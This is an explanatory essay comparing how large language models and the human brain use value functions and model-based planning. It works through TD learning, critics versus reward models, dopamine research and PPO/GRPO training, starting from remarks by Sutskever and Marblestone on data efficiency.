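# Value functions, model-based planning and data efficiency: how large language models compare with the human brain

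## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, after training on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. People learn to talk, drive and do arithmetic from a tiny fraction of that much experience. In late 2025 several prominent researchers suggested that part of the difference comes from two things that the brain has and the usual method of building a language model leaves out. One is a value function, a learned sense of how well things are going. The other is model-based planning, the ability to plan with an internal model of the world. Both terms are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with learning from rewards.

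Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025) that the machine-learning counterpart of an emotion should be "some kind of a value function thing". He added that the analogy was poor for now because value functions "don't play a very prominent role in the things people do". He said that in current training, a model takes thousands of steps, perhaps hundreds of thousands, towards solving a problem. A grader then scores the solution, and that single score becomes the training signal for every step, so the model learns nothing until it has produced a solution.

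A value function would let a model learn from a decision before seeing the final result. A chess player who blunders away a piece knows that the move was bad before the game ends. Similarly, a model that spends a thousand steps on one approach to a proof and then finds it unpromising could immediately use that as a signal about its decision to try the approach. Patel objected that it may be hard to learn how promising a half-finished attempt is, and that DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the reasoning model R1, had reported trouble with this. Sutskever put this down to a "lack of faith in deep learning".

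He qualified the claim in two ways. He expected developers to use value functions in future, "if not already", which left open the possibility that some already did. He also thought that a value function makes learning more efficient, but that anything it does can be done without it, "just more slowly". He thought the deeper problem was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and once worked on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, was blunter a month later on the same podcast, in Patel's *Adam Marblestone* (December 2025). He called it "crazy" that language models have no value functions. He pointed out that programs that learned to play Atari games a decade earlier already used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward from each available action. But he also said that he felt free to say this because Sutskever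 had said it, and that he had not "really worked on AI at all since LLMs took off". He added that he wasn't strongly claiming that language models can't get there.

Sutskever said that value functions were not prominent. Marblestone, retelling this, said they were absent, so the two statements are not fully independent expert opinions. Marblestone drew on his own field for the planning half of the claim, since he expects AI to converge eventually on something like the brain's model-based learning. He also had a hunch about innate reward functions, which differ from value functions (both are defined below).

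There is also some tension in Sutskever's remarks about how important the value function is. When Patel asked how a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours with no outside teacher scoring each manoeuvre, Sutskever credited the value function, which lets the learner sense straight away how badly the driving is going. That answer makes the value function sound central, while "just more slowly" makes it sound like a convenience. The two remarks are consistent if slowness means the number of attempts a learner needs, because then a missing value function is one cause of poor data efficiency, though not necessarily the main one. Someone could accept everything Sutskever said and still expect most of the gap between people and models to remain after adding a good value function.

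### Reward, value and prediction error

In reinforcement learning, an agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a rat, a chess program or a language model. Its policy is the rule that maps its current situation to an action, or to a probability for each possible action.

The reward function is the rule that says how good an outcome is at the moment it happens. The value function is a learned estimate of the total future reward to expect from the present situation. In symbols, the value of a situation s is

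V(s) = the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards still to come, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The expectation depends on the policy. A winning endgame is worth more to a grandmaster than to a beginner who will probably throw it away.

Chess shows how reward and value differ. The rules reward only winning, so a move that loses the queen gets zero reward, like every other move before the last, but the value of the position falls sharply. Value has to be learned, and the learned estimate can be wrong. Patel described value to Marblestone as a kind of stored summary of looking ahead to the reward many times, and Marblestone agreed that it was like a statistical average or a prediction.

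Learning a value function runs on the prediction error, which is the change in expected reward from one moment to the next, plus any reward just received:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The term δ, also called the temporal-difference (TD) error, is positive when things turn out better than estimated and negative when they turn out worse. After each step, the learner moves its estimate part of the way towards the new evidence: V(now) ← V(now) + αδ, where the learning rate α sets how far.

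In a minimal example, situation A always leads to situation B, B gives a reward of 1, and then the trial ends. The learning rate is 0.5, there is no discounting (γ = 1), and the values of A and B both start at 0.

On the first trial, the step from A to B brings no reward and B's value is still 0, so the error is 0 and V(A) stays at 0. B then gives a reward of 1. The error is 1 − 0 = 1, and V(B) rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second trial, the step from A to B again brings no reward, but B's value is now 0.5, so the error is 0.5 and V(A) rises to 0.25. B again gives a reward of 1, which is 0.5 more than expected, so V(B) rises to 0.75.

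| After trial | V(A) | V(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | 0.9375 |

Both values approach 1. A yields no reward itself, so its value comes entirely from B's. In a longer chain, value would spread back one situation at a time in the same way, until the value of the earliest situation predicted the final reward.

This is one solution to credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps in a long sequence caused its success or failure. It isn't always the quickest. A learner that waited until the end of the first trial and then credited both steps with the reward would have raised its estimate of A's value one trial sooner than in the table. A value function is more useful when sequences are long and mix good steps with bad ones, because the final outcome then gives little information about any particular step.

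### Learning from experience and planning ahead

The learner in this example is model-free, meaning that it learns from experience what brings reward, without predicting what each action will lead to. It stores two numbers, and neither records that A leads to B.

A model-based agent instead stores the facts that A leads to B and that B gives a reward of 1. These facts form a very small world model, an internal representation of how situations change that the agent can use for prediction. To calculate A's value, the agent runs the model forward and adds up the predicted rewards.

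Now let both agents learn until each puts A and B at 1, and then remove the reward. Tell the model-based agent that B pays nothing. It changes one entry, recalculates, and gets 0 for A without taking a step. The model-free agent has nowhere to put the news. It has to go back through A and B and be disappointed:

| Unrewarded trips | V(A) | V(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
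| 3 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

V(A) does not change on the first trip, because the agent still expects the full reward as it moves from A to B. Suppose each trip begins with a choice between A and an alternative with a known value of 0.6. The model-based agent switches to the alternative at once, while the model-free agent makes three wasted trips first.

Planning requires the agent to compute each time it makes a decision, and the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of possible actions and how far ahead the agent looks. If the world model is wrong, the plan will be wrong too. Looking up stored values takes little computation, but those values can become outdated.

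Strong chess and Go programs combine a value function with planning. They search some moves ahead with a model of the game, then apply a learned value function to the positions where the search stops. An agent can also have just one of the two. The learner in the first table has a value function but doesn't plan, while a program that searches a simple game to its end plans without stored values. So whether language models lack value functions and whether they fail to plan are separate questions, and evidence on one doesn't settle the other.

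### How a language model is made

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks in which the computation at each point in a text can draw on everything before that point. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any sequence of tokens, the network outputs a probability for each possible next token.

Developers first train the network on next-token prediction, which means predicting the next piece of text from the text before it. As in most machine learning, they choose a loss function and adjust the network's parameters to reduce it, a procedure that *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) explains from first principles. The loss here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11.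 This first stage, called pre-training, consists entirely of repeating this process over trillions of tokens.

Marblestone stressed to Patel that next-token prediction is a very specific kind of prediction. A language model natively predicts the next token from all the tokens before it. It can learn to fill a gap in the middle of a sentence, but it isn't trained specifically to do that. By contrast, he thinks a region of the brain's cortex may be able to predict any part of its input from any other part.

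More importantly for this question, the model's guesses during next-token prediction don't affect what comes next, because the next token is already in the data. The model therefore takes no actions that lead to better or worse situations, and it receives no reward in the sense defined above.

During the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes its own text, so the terms used to describe agents apply directly. The policy is the language model, the situation is the prompt plus everything written so far, and each action is choosing the next token. The model usually receives a reward only when its answer is complete.

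The reward comes from one of two main sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, developers train a second network to predict those preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that this network scores highly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's final answer, such as a number or code that must pass tests. Developers rely heavily on verifiable rewards to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

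### Reward models and critics

The network that learns people's preferences is a reward model. It does a different job from a value function, but the two are easy to confuse because both are neural networks that read text and output a number for how good it is.

A reward model substitutes for the reward function. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the most common type, named after the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If two answers to the same prompt score r₁ and r₂, the model predicts that people will prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁−r₂)), which is about 73% for a one-point lead and 88% for a two-point lead. The training data are human judgments, usually of finished answers.

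A critic is a separate network, or part of one, that developers train during reinforcement learning to output the value function. It reads an unfinished answer and estimates the reward that the finished one will get. It learns from the language model's own attempts. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual training loss as (r + γV(next) − V(now))², the square of the prediction error from the A-to-B example. Because value depends on the policy, the critic has to keep learning as the language model improves, while a reward model can stay fixed.

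Suppose a model is working out 17 × 24. It splits the problem into 17 × 20 and 17 × 4, correctly gets 340 for the first part, but writes 58 instead of 68 for the second and finishes with 398. The checker compares this with 408 and gives the whole answer a reward of 0. A good critic might have estimated the chance of success at 0.9 before the mistake and 0.1 just after it, which gives a prediction error of −0.8 at the token where the mistake occurred. The final reward of 0 then adds an error of only −0.1. Without a critic, in the simplest form of training, the correct opening steps are penalized as much as the mistake.

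The same test applies to a case that Patel raised, in which developers use one language model to judge the work of another. If the judge grades finished answers, it is a source of reward. It acts as a value function only if it estimates from unfinished work how that work will turn out.

### Four questions in one

"Language models lack value functions and planning" can mean at least four things, and people who argue about it are often answering different ones.

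1. Is the part in the training method? Do developers train a critic, or build in a planner?
2. Does the part arise inside the trained model, whether or not anyone put it there?
3. Does the model's behaviour show it?
4. Does its absence matter?

Sutskever's remark about prominence, like Marblestone's "crazy", concerns the training method. This is the easiest of the four to check, at least where developers publish their methods. But developers typically set a critic aside once training ends, so knowing that a model was trained with one doesn't show that the deployed model has one.

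The reverse can also happen. Text is full of people judging how things are going, giving up on bad ideas and explaining what led to what, and a network that predicts such text well may have to represent some of this internally. Patel asked Sutskever whether something like a value function might come implicitly from pre-training. "I think it could," Sutskever said, though he did not find it obvious. To find out, researchers have to look inside trained networks, for instance for a signal that tracks the chance of success partway through an answer.

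Behaviour is a different kind of evidence. In the A-to-B example, an experimenter can tell the agent that the reward is gone and see whether its choices change before it goes back to look. An immediate change suggests planning but does not prove it, because a large enough table of memorised responses could produce the same choices as a planner in every situation tested. Behavioural tests are therefore stronger evidence when the situations are new.

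If Sutskever is right that a value function only saves time, then a developer with enough computing power and practice problems can do without one, and its absence will matter most where attempts are slow, expensive or few. Marblestone found it remarkable that such a crude kind of reinforcement learning works as well as it does. Talking with Patel about evolution, which works without foresight, he wondered whether simple algorithms "can just get you anything if you do it enough".

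## Does the human brain use value functions and model-based planning?

The comparison between language models and the brain only works if the brain uses both value functions and model-based planning. Most of the evidence for value functions comes from brain recordings in monkeys, rats and mice. The evidence for planning comes more from behaviour, and much of it concerns people.

### What dopamine neurons do

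Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons use to signal to others. Most of the neurons that release it are in the midbrain, and their fibres reach the frontal cortex and the striatum, a deep structure involved in motivation and choosing actions. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared recordings from these neurons in monkeys with the prediction error of temporal-difference (TD) learning.

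In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on instead and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing rate dropped well below normal when the juice should have come, more than a second after the light. Nothing happened in the room at that moment, so the dip had to come from a learned expectation of when the juice would arrive.

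The TD formula gives the same pattern. Suppose the juice is a reward of 1 and there is no discounting. Before training, every value is 0, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. After training, the light has a value of 1. The monkey can't predict when the light will come on, so the value just before it is close to 0, and the light produces an error of about 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The error is then 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 if the juice arrives and 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 if it doesn't.

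The dopamine neurons behaved like the prediction error. A neuron that signalled reward would have kept responding to the juice, and one that signalled value would have stayed active from the light until the juice, but the dopamine neurons did neither. If they signal the error, some other part of the brain must hold the estimate of value used to calculate it.

Recordings alone can't show that the error causes learning, so researchers turned to an effect called blocking. If an animal has learned that one cue predicts food, and that cue then appears together with a second one before the same food, the animal learns almost nothing about the second cue. The first cue already predicts the food, which leaves no error to learn from. In a 2013 experiment described by Technology Networks, Steinberg and colleagues used laser light to activate rats' dopamine neurons just as the expected reward arrived.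 This created an artificial error, and the rats then did learn about the second cue.

### Learning forwards or backwards

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argued that researchers had tested this theory only in situations where a rival theory makes much the same predictions. The rival theory is called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), for adjusted net contingency for causal relations. In this theory, when something important happens, such as a reward, the animal looks back in memory for whatever tends to come before it, and dopamine marks the event as one whose cause is worth finding.

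A backward-looking learner can still predict the future, by using Bayes' rule:

p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

Suppose a cue comes before 90% of rewards but occurs three times as often as rewards do. A reward then follows the cue 30% of the time (0.9 × 1/3).

Jeong's team ran eleven tests in mice, measuring dopamine release in a part of the striatum where support for the prediction-error theory was strongest. In the simplest test, untrained mice got drops of sugar water at random, one every 12 seconds on average. A prediction error should be largest for the first drops, which are unexpected, and then shrink a little. Instead, the dopamine response grew in every mouse, even though the mice had licked eagerly from the first drop. In another test, the researchers taught mice that sugar water came 3 seconds after a tone, then lengthened the wait to 9 seconds. Discounting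 should have weakened the response to the tone, but the response barely changed. In a third test, one cue led to a second cue and then to the reward, and the researchers suppressed dopamine between the second cue and the reward. Under their TD model, the mice should have learned nothing, but all of them learned.

These results count against the usual TD models, though Jeong's team conceded that they could not rule out every TD model. A TD learner has to divide time into situations before it can assign values to them, and nobody knows how a mouse does this. Modellers therefore have to choose a division themselves, and with enough freedom in that choice they can fit a TD model to many different results.

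Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) used some of that freedom in the main reply, *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They taught mice that an odour brought water 75% of the time. One group then got extra water without warning, while another got the same amount of extra water after a new odour. In both groups the original odour now came before only half of the rewards, so a simple backward-looking learner should have responded to it equally in both. But only the mice given unannounced water licked less in response to the original odour, and their dopamine response to it fell further than the other group's.

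TD learning attributes the difference to the value of the wait between trials. Unannounced water raises that value. The error at the odour is the odour's value minus the value of the moment before, so it shrinks. When an odour announces the extra water, the wait keeps a low value and the error shrinks less. This explanation depends on how the model represents the wait. For instance, a model that tracked time perfectly predicted a drop in both groups. But when Qian's team trained neural networks by TD learning, the networks developed a suitable representation without the researchers designing it.

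A commentary, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), took the study as reaffirming the TD theory. The other side disagreed, and *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (January 2026) proposed that mice treat two odours that lead to the same water as partly interchangeable. On this account, a familiar kind of cue still precedes every signalled reward, which protects the original association.

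A month later, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) reported a result that is harder for standard TD models to explain, in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. Mice that heard a tone and got sugar water about once a minute took 94 trials on average to learn the connection, while mice that had ten minutes between trials took about nine. Total training time was about the same, because the number of trials needed fell in proportion to the gap between them. This rule held for gaps from 30 seconds to ten minutes, but at an hour mice needed 3.6 trials when the rule predicted 1.3. Giving mice only six trials a day, still a minute apart, did not speed up learning, so the cause wasn't just having fewer trials in a day. ANCCR predicts the rule because it ties the amount learned from each reward to the time since the last one. The TD models that Burke's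 team fitted did not reproduce it.

That finding matters for data efficiency whichever theory is correct. If a mouse learns as much from nine widely spaced experiences as from 94 closely spaced ones, the number of experiences is a poor measure of how efficiently a brain learns.

The latest evidence favours TD learning again. *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, June 2026) describes work by Naoshige Uchida's group at Harvard, which also produced the Qian study. The researchers stimulated a type of neuron in the mouse striatum whose activity grows in response to cues that predict reward. Dopamine neurons responded with a burst of activity, followed by slightly delayed inhibition. If the striatal neurons carry an estimate of value, adding their signal and subtracting a delayed copy gives roughly V(next) − V(now), which is most of the TD formula. Untrained mice showed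 the same response, so the circuit seems to be innate. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, told Mesa that this doesn't "totally rule out" his model, which also compares the present with the moment before. Uchida did not claim that all reward learning depends on TD errors, or even on dopamine.

Researchers on both sides also use licking to measure what a mouse expects, which may be a mistake. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* reports that when extra rewards weaken a cue, licking follows the dopamine response rather than the model's estimate of value.

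In both theories the animal learns to predict rewards, so both include something like a value estimate. They differ on how the brain arrives at it and what dopamine contributes. Dopamine may also be involved in learning more than value. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) gave animals a reward and then a cue. Animals normally learn from this how the cue relates to that particular reward, but silencing their dopamine neurons between the reward and the cue prevented this learning. The team concluded that dopamine is a general teaching signal. In *Dopaminergic prediction errors in the ventral tegmental area reflect a multithreaded predictive model*, Takahashi, Stalnaker and colleagues (2023) likewise found errors that a single chain of predictions couldn't explain. If these teams are right, dopamine could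 also help to build a world model.

### Whether choosing requires values

Some neuroscientists doubt that the brain usually computes values when it makes a choice. Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), point out that a very thirsty person can choose an orange over a car without computing a value for either. People looking for a flat tend to compare rents, then floor areas, then locations, without working out a total score for each flat.

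In a 2015 experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two other options lost less often. They then had to choose between the option that won less often in the first pair and the option that lost less often in the second. They tended to choose the one from the second pair. People who had learned only which option was better in each pair would do this, but people who had stored a value for each option would not.

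Hayden and Niv are also unconvinced by neurons whose activity goes up and down with value. Attention, effort and the identity of the reward go up and down with it too. In the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, a neuron may respond strongly to an option when the alternative is worse and weakly when the alternative is better, which looks more like a preference than a value. They wanted to see whether two offers of 0.1 ml of juice produce the same response as one offer of 0.2 ml, and knew of nobody who had checked. (Similar caution is in order about the value-like neurons that researchers have reported in language models.)

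However, by "value" they mean the worth of a single item, which is closer to reward than to the total future reward that a value function estimates. They favour the idea that the brain instead learns directly which action to take, and one of their main examples is a system with an actor and a critic. The actor stores only tendencies to act, while the critic learns the value of each situation and uses prediction errors to train the actor. So the brain could make choices the way they suggest and still have a value function.

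In *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, Fox and Loewenstein (2025) accept that the evidence for neurons that represent action values is weaker than researchers once thought. An action value is the total future reward to expect after taking a particular action. Loewenstein had contributed to that doubt in 2018, when he and Lotem Elber-Dorozko showed that standard methods also "found" action values in the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, where there were none.

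But a learner that stores no action values still has to know how well an action worked before it can make that action more or less likely. In the simplest method, the learner uses the total reward that followed the action, then forgets it. Fox and Loewenstein call this a volatile representation of value. It isn't a value function in the sense used here, because the learner never stores an estimate. The learner must also remember everything it did until the outcome is known, whereas stored values would let it learn at each step without keeping that record. That would be an advantage for an animal whose actions are rewarded hours later, although it doesn't prove that animals evolved to store values.

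### Devaluation and the two-step task

Marblestone told Patel that parts of the striatum are thought to do simple model-free learning, choosing from a fairly small set of actions, while the cortex learns a world model that includes when rewards come. Researchers have used two kinds of experiment to try to distinguish model-free choices from those based on a world model.

Reward devaluation puts a rat in the same position as the two agents in the A-to-B example, whose reward disappeared. In a 1982 experiment, Christopher Adams trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. He then gave them pellets away from the lever, followed by an injection that made them ill. When he returned them to the lever, he gave them no pellets, so they couldn't learn by pressing that it now led to something unpleasant. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses in training pressed less than rats that had not come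 to dislike the pellets. They must have combined two facts they had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. Rats that had made 500 rewarded presses kept pressing, as a model-free learner would.

Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and Bernard Balleine later found that these two patterns depend on different parts of the striatum. Rats with damage to the outer part of the upper striatum stayed sensitive to devaluation even after long training, while damage to the inner part made rats insensitive even after short training.

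People pass devaluation tests easily. After eating their fill of one food, they stop working for it. It has been harder to train people to respond out of habit, as overtrained rats do. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported in 2009 that long training made people keep responding for a snack they no longer wanted, but in 2018 de Wit and colleagues published five failed attempts to produce such habits.

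Devaluation affects dopamine too. In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner* (Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues, 2016), rats filled up on either food or sugar water and then chose between the two. Dopamine release fell for whichever they had just consumed, and returned to normal once they were hungry again. A fixed table of stored values could not adjust so fast. However, the rats might have learned separate values for each reward when hungry and when full, which would not require planning.

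The two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, tests for both strategies on every trial. A person first chooses between two symbols. Each symbol leads to its own pair of further options 70% of the time and to the other symbol's pair 30% of the time. The person then picks one option from the pair they reach and either wins money or doesn't. The chances of winning drift slowly, so the person has to keep learning which options are best.

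Trials with a rare transition distinguish model-free learners from planners. Suppose someone chooses symbol 1, unexpectedly lands on the second pair, and wins. A model-free learner raises its estimate of symbol 1's value, because a win followed that choice. A planner knows that symbol 2 is more likely to lead back to the second pair. If both pairs were worth 0.5 and the win raises the second to 0.7, then symbol 1 is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56 and symbol 2 is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64, so the planner switches to symbol 2.

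| What happened last time | Model-free learner's next first choice | Planner's next first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Usual transition, win | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare transition, win | Repeat | Switch |
| Usual transition, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no win | Switch | Repeat |

Daw's participants used both model-free learning and model-based planning. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice after either kind of transition, as in the model-free column, but the effect was stronger after a usual transition, as expected from planning. In brain scans, activity in the striatum reflected both model-free and model-based prediction errors, with more weight on the model-based errors in people whose choices were more model-based.

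The pattern has explanations other than people blending two systems. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported in 2020 that people given clearer instructions behaved almost entirely like planners. They also showed that someone who plans with a mistaken idea of the task can look like they are using a mixture. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* notes that later work found mixed patterns in animals as well as people, and that scores on the task don't closely match other measures of habit. Its own model, which favours simple descriptions of behaviour, can produce intermediate patterns without a fixed division into two systems. These findings cast little doubt on planning in people, but the evidence for a separate model-free system looks weaker.

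### Replay and learned rules

Planning should produce detectable activity in the brain, and the obvious place to look for it is the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories. The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires when an animal is in a particular spot. When a rat rests or sleeps, its place cells often fire again in the order of a route it has run, compressed into a fraction of a second, a process called replay.

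David Foster and Matthew Wilson found in 2006 that when rats reached the end of a track, their brains replayed the run backwards. Backward order is useful for learning values. In the A-to-B example, V(A) stayed at 0 after the first trial because the learner updated A before B. If it had updated B first, a single trip would have raised V(B) to 0.5 and V(A) to 0.25. People seem to do something similar. Yunzhe Liu and colleagues reported in 2021 that after a reward, people's brains replayed in reverse a route they had not just taken. In their study, this replay was associated with more efficient learning about such routes.

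It is less clear whether rats also use replay to plan. In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and Foster found that before rats set off for a place where they expected food, their place cells often traced a path to it. But in a 2021 study by Anna Gillespie and colleagues, rats in a maze with a changing goal mostly replayed places where they had been rewarded before and places they hadn't visited recently. The replays did not predict where the rats went next. So replay may do more to maintain memories and update values than to choose the next move.

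In *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning* (2023), Momchil Tomov and colleagues looked for a world model in the brain. They scanned people who were learning simple Atari-style games, and compared the scans with a program that learns a game's rules and uses them to plan. The rules cover what kinds of object there are, what happens when they collide, and what wins or loses the game. Activity in the prefrontal cortex matched the rules the program had learned, and activity there and in visual areas matched the moments when it revised them. This is good evidence that the brain keeps track of something like rules, but a match of this kind can't show that the brain uses them to look ahead as the program does.

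### Where rewards come from

A value function needs rewards to learn from, and in an animal these must ultimately come from its genes. This is easier to picture for food and pain than for embarrassment. Marblestone gave Patel the hypothetical example of having annoyed a famous AI researcher by misdescribing the researcher's theory on a podcast. Podcasts are too recent to have shaped human evolution, so how does the brain connect that thought to an innate sense of shame?

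Marblestone's answer comes from Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who works on AI safety. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, learns nearly all its content during life and builds the world model. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hard-wired. It produces innate reactions and rewards, and has crude senses of its own. For example, the superior colliculus can detect faces and threats without the cortex.

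Marblestone explained the link between the two with a spider:

1. Something small and dark skitters towards a person. The steering subsystem detects it and triggers a flinch, which also counts as a negative reward.
2. A group of neurons in the learning subsystem, perhaps in the amygdala, learns to predict the flinch a moment before it happens. Each real flinch, or its absence, tells these neurons whether they were right.
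3. The predictor takes its input from the world model, which contains concepts as well as sights. It can therefore learn that whatever represents "spider" in the cortex tends to come before a flinch.
4. Later someone says "There's a spider on your back." The words activate the concept, the concept activates the predictor, and the predictor sets off the innate reaction. The person has never had a flinch paired with that sentence.

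Byrnes proposes that the brain has many such predictors, for tasting salt, meeting a friend, being near someone of high status and so on. One predicts how good things are overall, which is roughly what a critic does. The genes have to specify only the reaction and the wiring for each predictor, and the brain learns the rest.

An experiment with very salty water fits the theory well. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that the appearance of a lever meant an unpleasant squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it, before they had tasted salt in their new state. If they had relied on a stored value for the lever, they would have stayed away. A learned prediction of salt, evaluated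 by an innate circuit that responds to the body's need for it, would explain why they approached. Ordinary model-based planning would explain it too, so the experiment supports the general idea without confirming Byrnes's anatomy.

Marblestone hypothesizes that evolved reward and loss functions explain much of why people learn so fast. AI developers tend to use one simple loss function, such as next-token prediction. He thinks evolution may have built many, for different brain areas and stages of development, which would amount to a curriculum. This would also help explain how such a small genome can support fast learning. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which at two bits each is only about 750 megabytes. That is far too little to contain much learned knowledge, but as Patel noted, a reward function can be very short.

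Marblestone cited maps of the brain's cell types as evidence. The steering regions contain far more varied and unusual cell types than the cortex, as one would expect if they were full of purpose-built circuits. But the hypothalamus also controls hormones, temperature, thirst and sleep, which would require specialised cells anyway. The maps don't show what the circuits do or whether such circuits speed up learning. Marblestone called the idea about loss functions a "hunch" and Byrnes's synthesis "very speculative", and both descriptions seem fair.

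### The man who lost his emotions

As a different kind of evidence for the importance of value functions, Sutskever told Patel about a man whose brain damage had left him unable to feel emotion. The man was still articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever took this as a hint that emotions work as a value function.

He didn't name the patient, but the story closely matches "Elliot", whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio described in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Surgeons had removed a tumour from Elliot's brain, along with damaged tissue from the lower and inner parts of his frontal lobes. His intelligence and memory still tested as normal or better, but he lost his job, went bankrupt in a venture that friends had warned him about, and divorced twice. He could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort documents, or hours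 comparing restaurants. The detail about socks doesn't seem to come from Damasio, though Elliot had similar trouble with small decisions. His emotions were severely blunted but perhaps not gone, since Damasio mentions rare, brief flashes of anger.

In the laboratory, Elliot could list possible actions in a social situation and predict their consequences, but after one such session he remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. This fits Sutskever's reading very well, because it sounds as if Elliot's world model still worked but he could no longer tell which of the predicted outcomes to prefer.

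However, the surgery may have damaged his thinking as well as his feelings. Paul Eslinger and Damasio called the case a "severe disturbance of higher cognition" in the title of the 1985 paper that first described it. Standard tests can miss problems with setting priorities or knowing when to stop deliberating, and these problems alone could explain his trouble choosing restaurants.

Later research on other patients gives the objection some support. People with damage in this area do badly at a gambling game in which two decks of cards pay well at first but lose money in the long run. Damasio's group attributed this to the loss of emotional signals that warn against the bad decks. But Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reported in 2005 that such patients did about as well as healthy people once the cards were reordered so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. The patients seemed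 to have trouble changing their minds after early success. That could be a failure to update a value estimate or a more general difficulty in revising beliefs. Elliot's case is consistent with Sutskever's idea, but we can't use it to separate emotion from the thinking that normally goes with it, or to learn how quickly people learn.

### How firm the conclusions are

There is good evidence that the brain has something like a value function and that it plans, in the broad sense of both terms. People and other mammals learn to predict rewards, dopamine neurons respond to changes in what an animal can expect, and artificial dopamine signals can cause learning. People can also change a choice by working out its consequences, without experiencing them first.

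Researchers still disagree about whether dopamine carries the TD error or a backward-looking signal that resembles it, whether the brain stores a value for each action, and whether people's habits in the laboratory come from a separate model-free system. The role of replay in planning is also unsettled.

Byrnes's wiring scheme, the idea that emotions are the brain's value function, and Marblestone's explanation of fast human learning are all conjectures. They are also the claims that would connect value functions to the data gap. Neuroscience gives good reason to think that brains predict reward and plan, but so far very little reason to think that this is why people need so much less data than language models.

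## Are large language models trained with value functions?

Some large language models are trained with value functions. When developers first trained chatbots on human feedback, around 2022, they normally used a critic, which is a learned value function. Most published methods had dropped the critic by 2025, and in 2026 at least one large developer brought it back. Marblestone's complaint that language models have no value functions reasonably described common practice in late 2025, though some researchers were training models with critics at the time.

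### From PPO to GRPO

OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), the forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from a reward model built on human preferences, using an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). After each batch of answers, PPO makes a token more likely if it led to a better result than expected, and less likely if it led to a worse one. To keep training stable, PPO stops pushing a token's probability further in the same direction once it has changed by a set proportion, often 20%.

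The amount by which a token beat expectations is its advantage, A. PPO calculates this from the critic's prediction errors:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Each δ is the error from the A-to-B example, r + γV(next) − V(now). The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a token's credit relies on the critic's estimates. At λ = 0, only the next error counts, so the credit depends almost entirely on those estimates. At λ = 1, with no discounting, the intermediate estimates cancel out, and the credit is the final reward minus V(now), the reward the critic expected.

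DeepSeek introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and their average reward serves as the expectation. If answer i gets reward rᵢ, every token in it gets the same advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

GRPO became the usual choice after DeepSeek used it to train R1. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), open-source developers said they abandoned critics because critics take up memory, complicate the code and give unreliable estimates.

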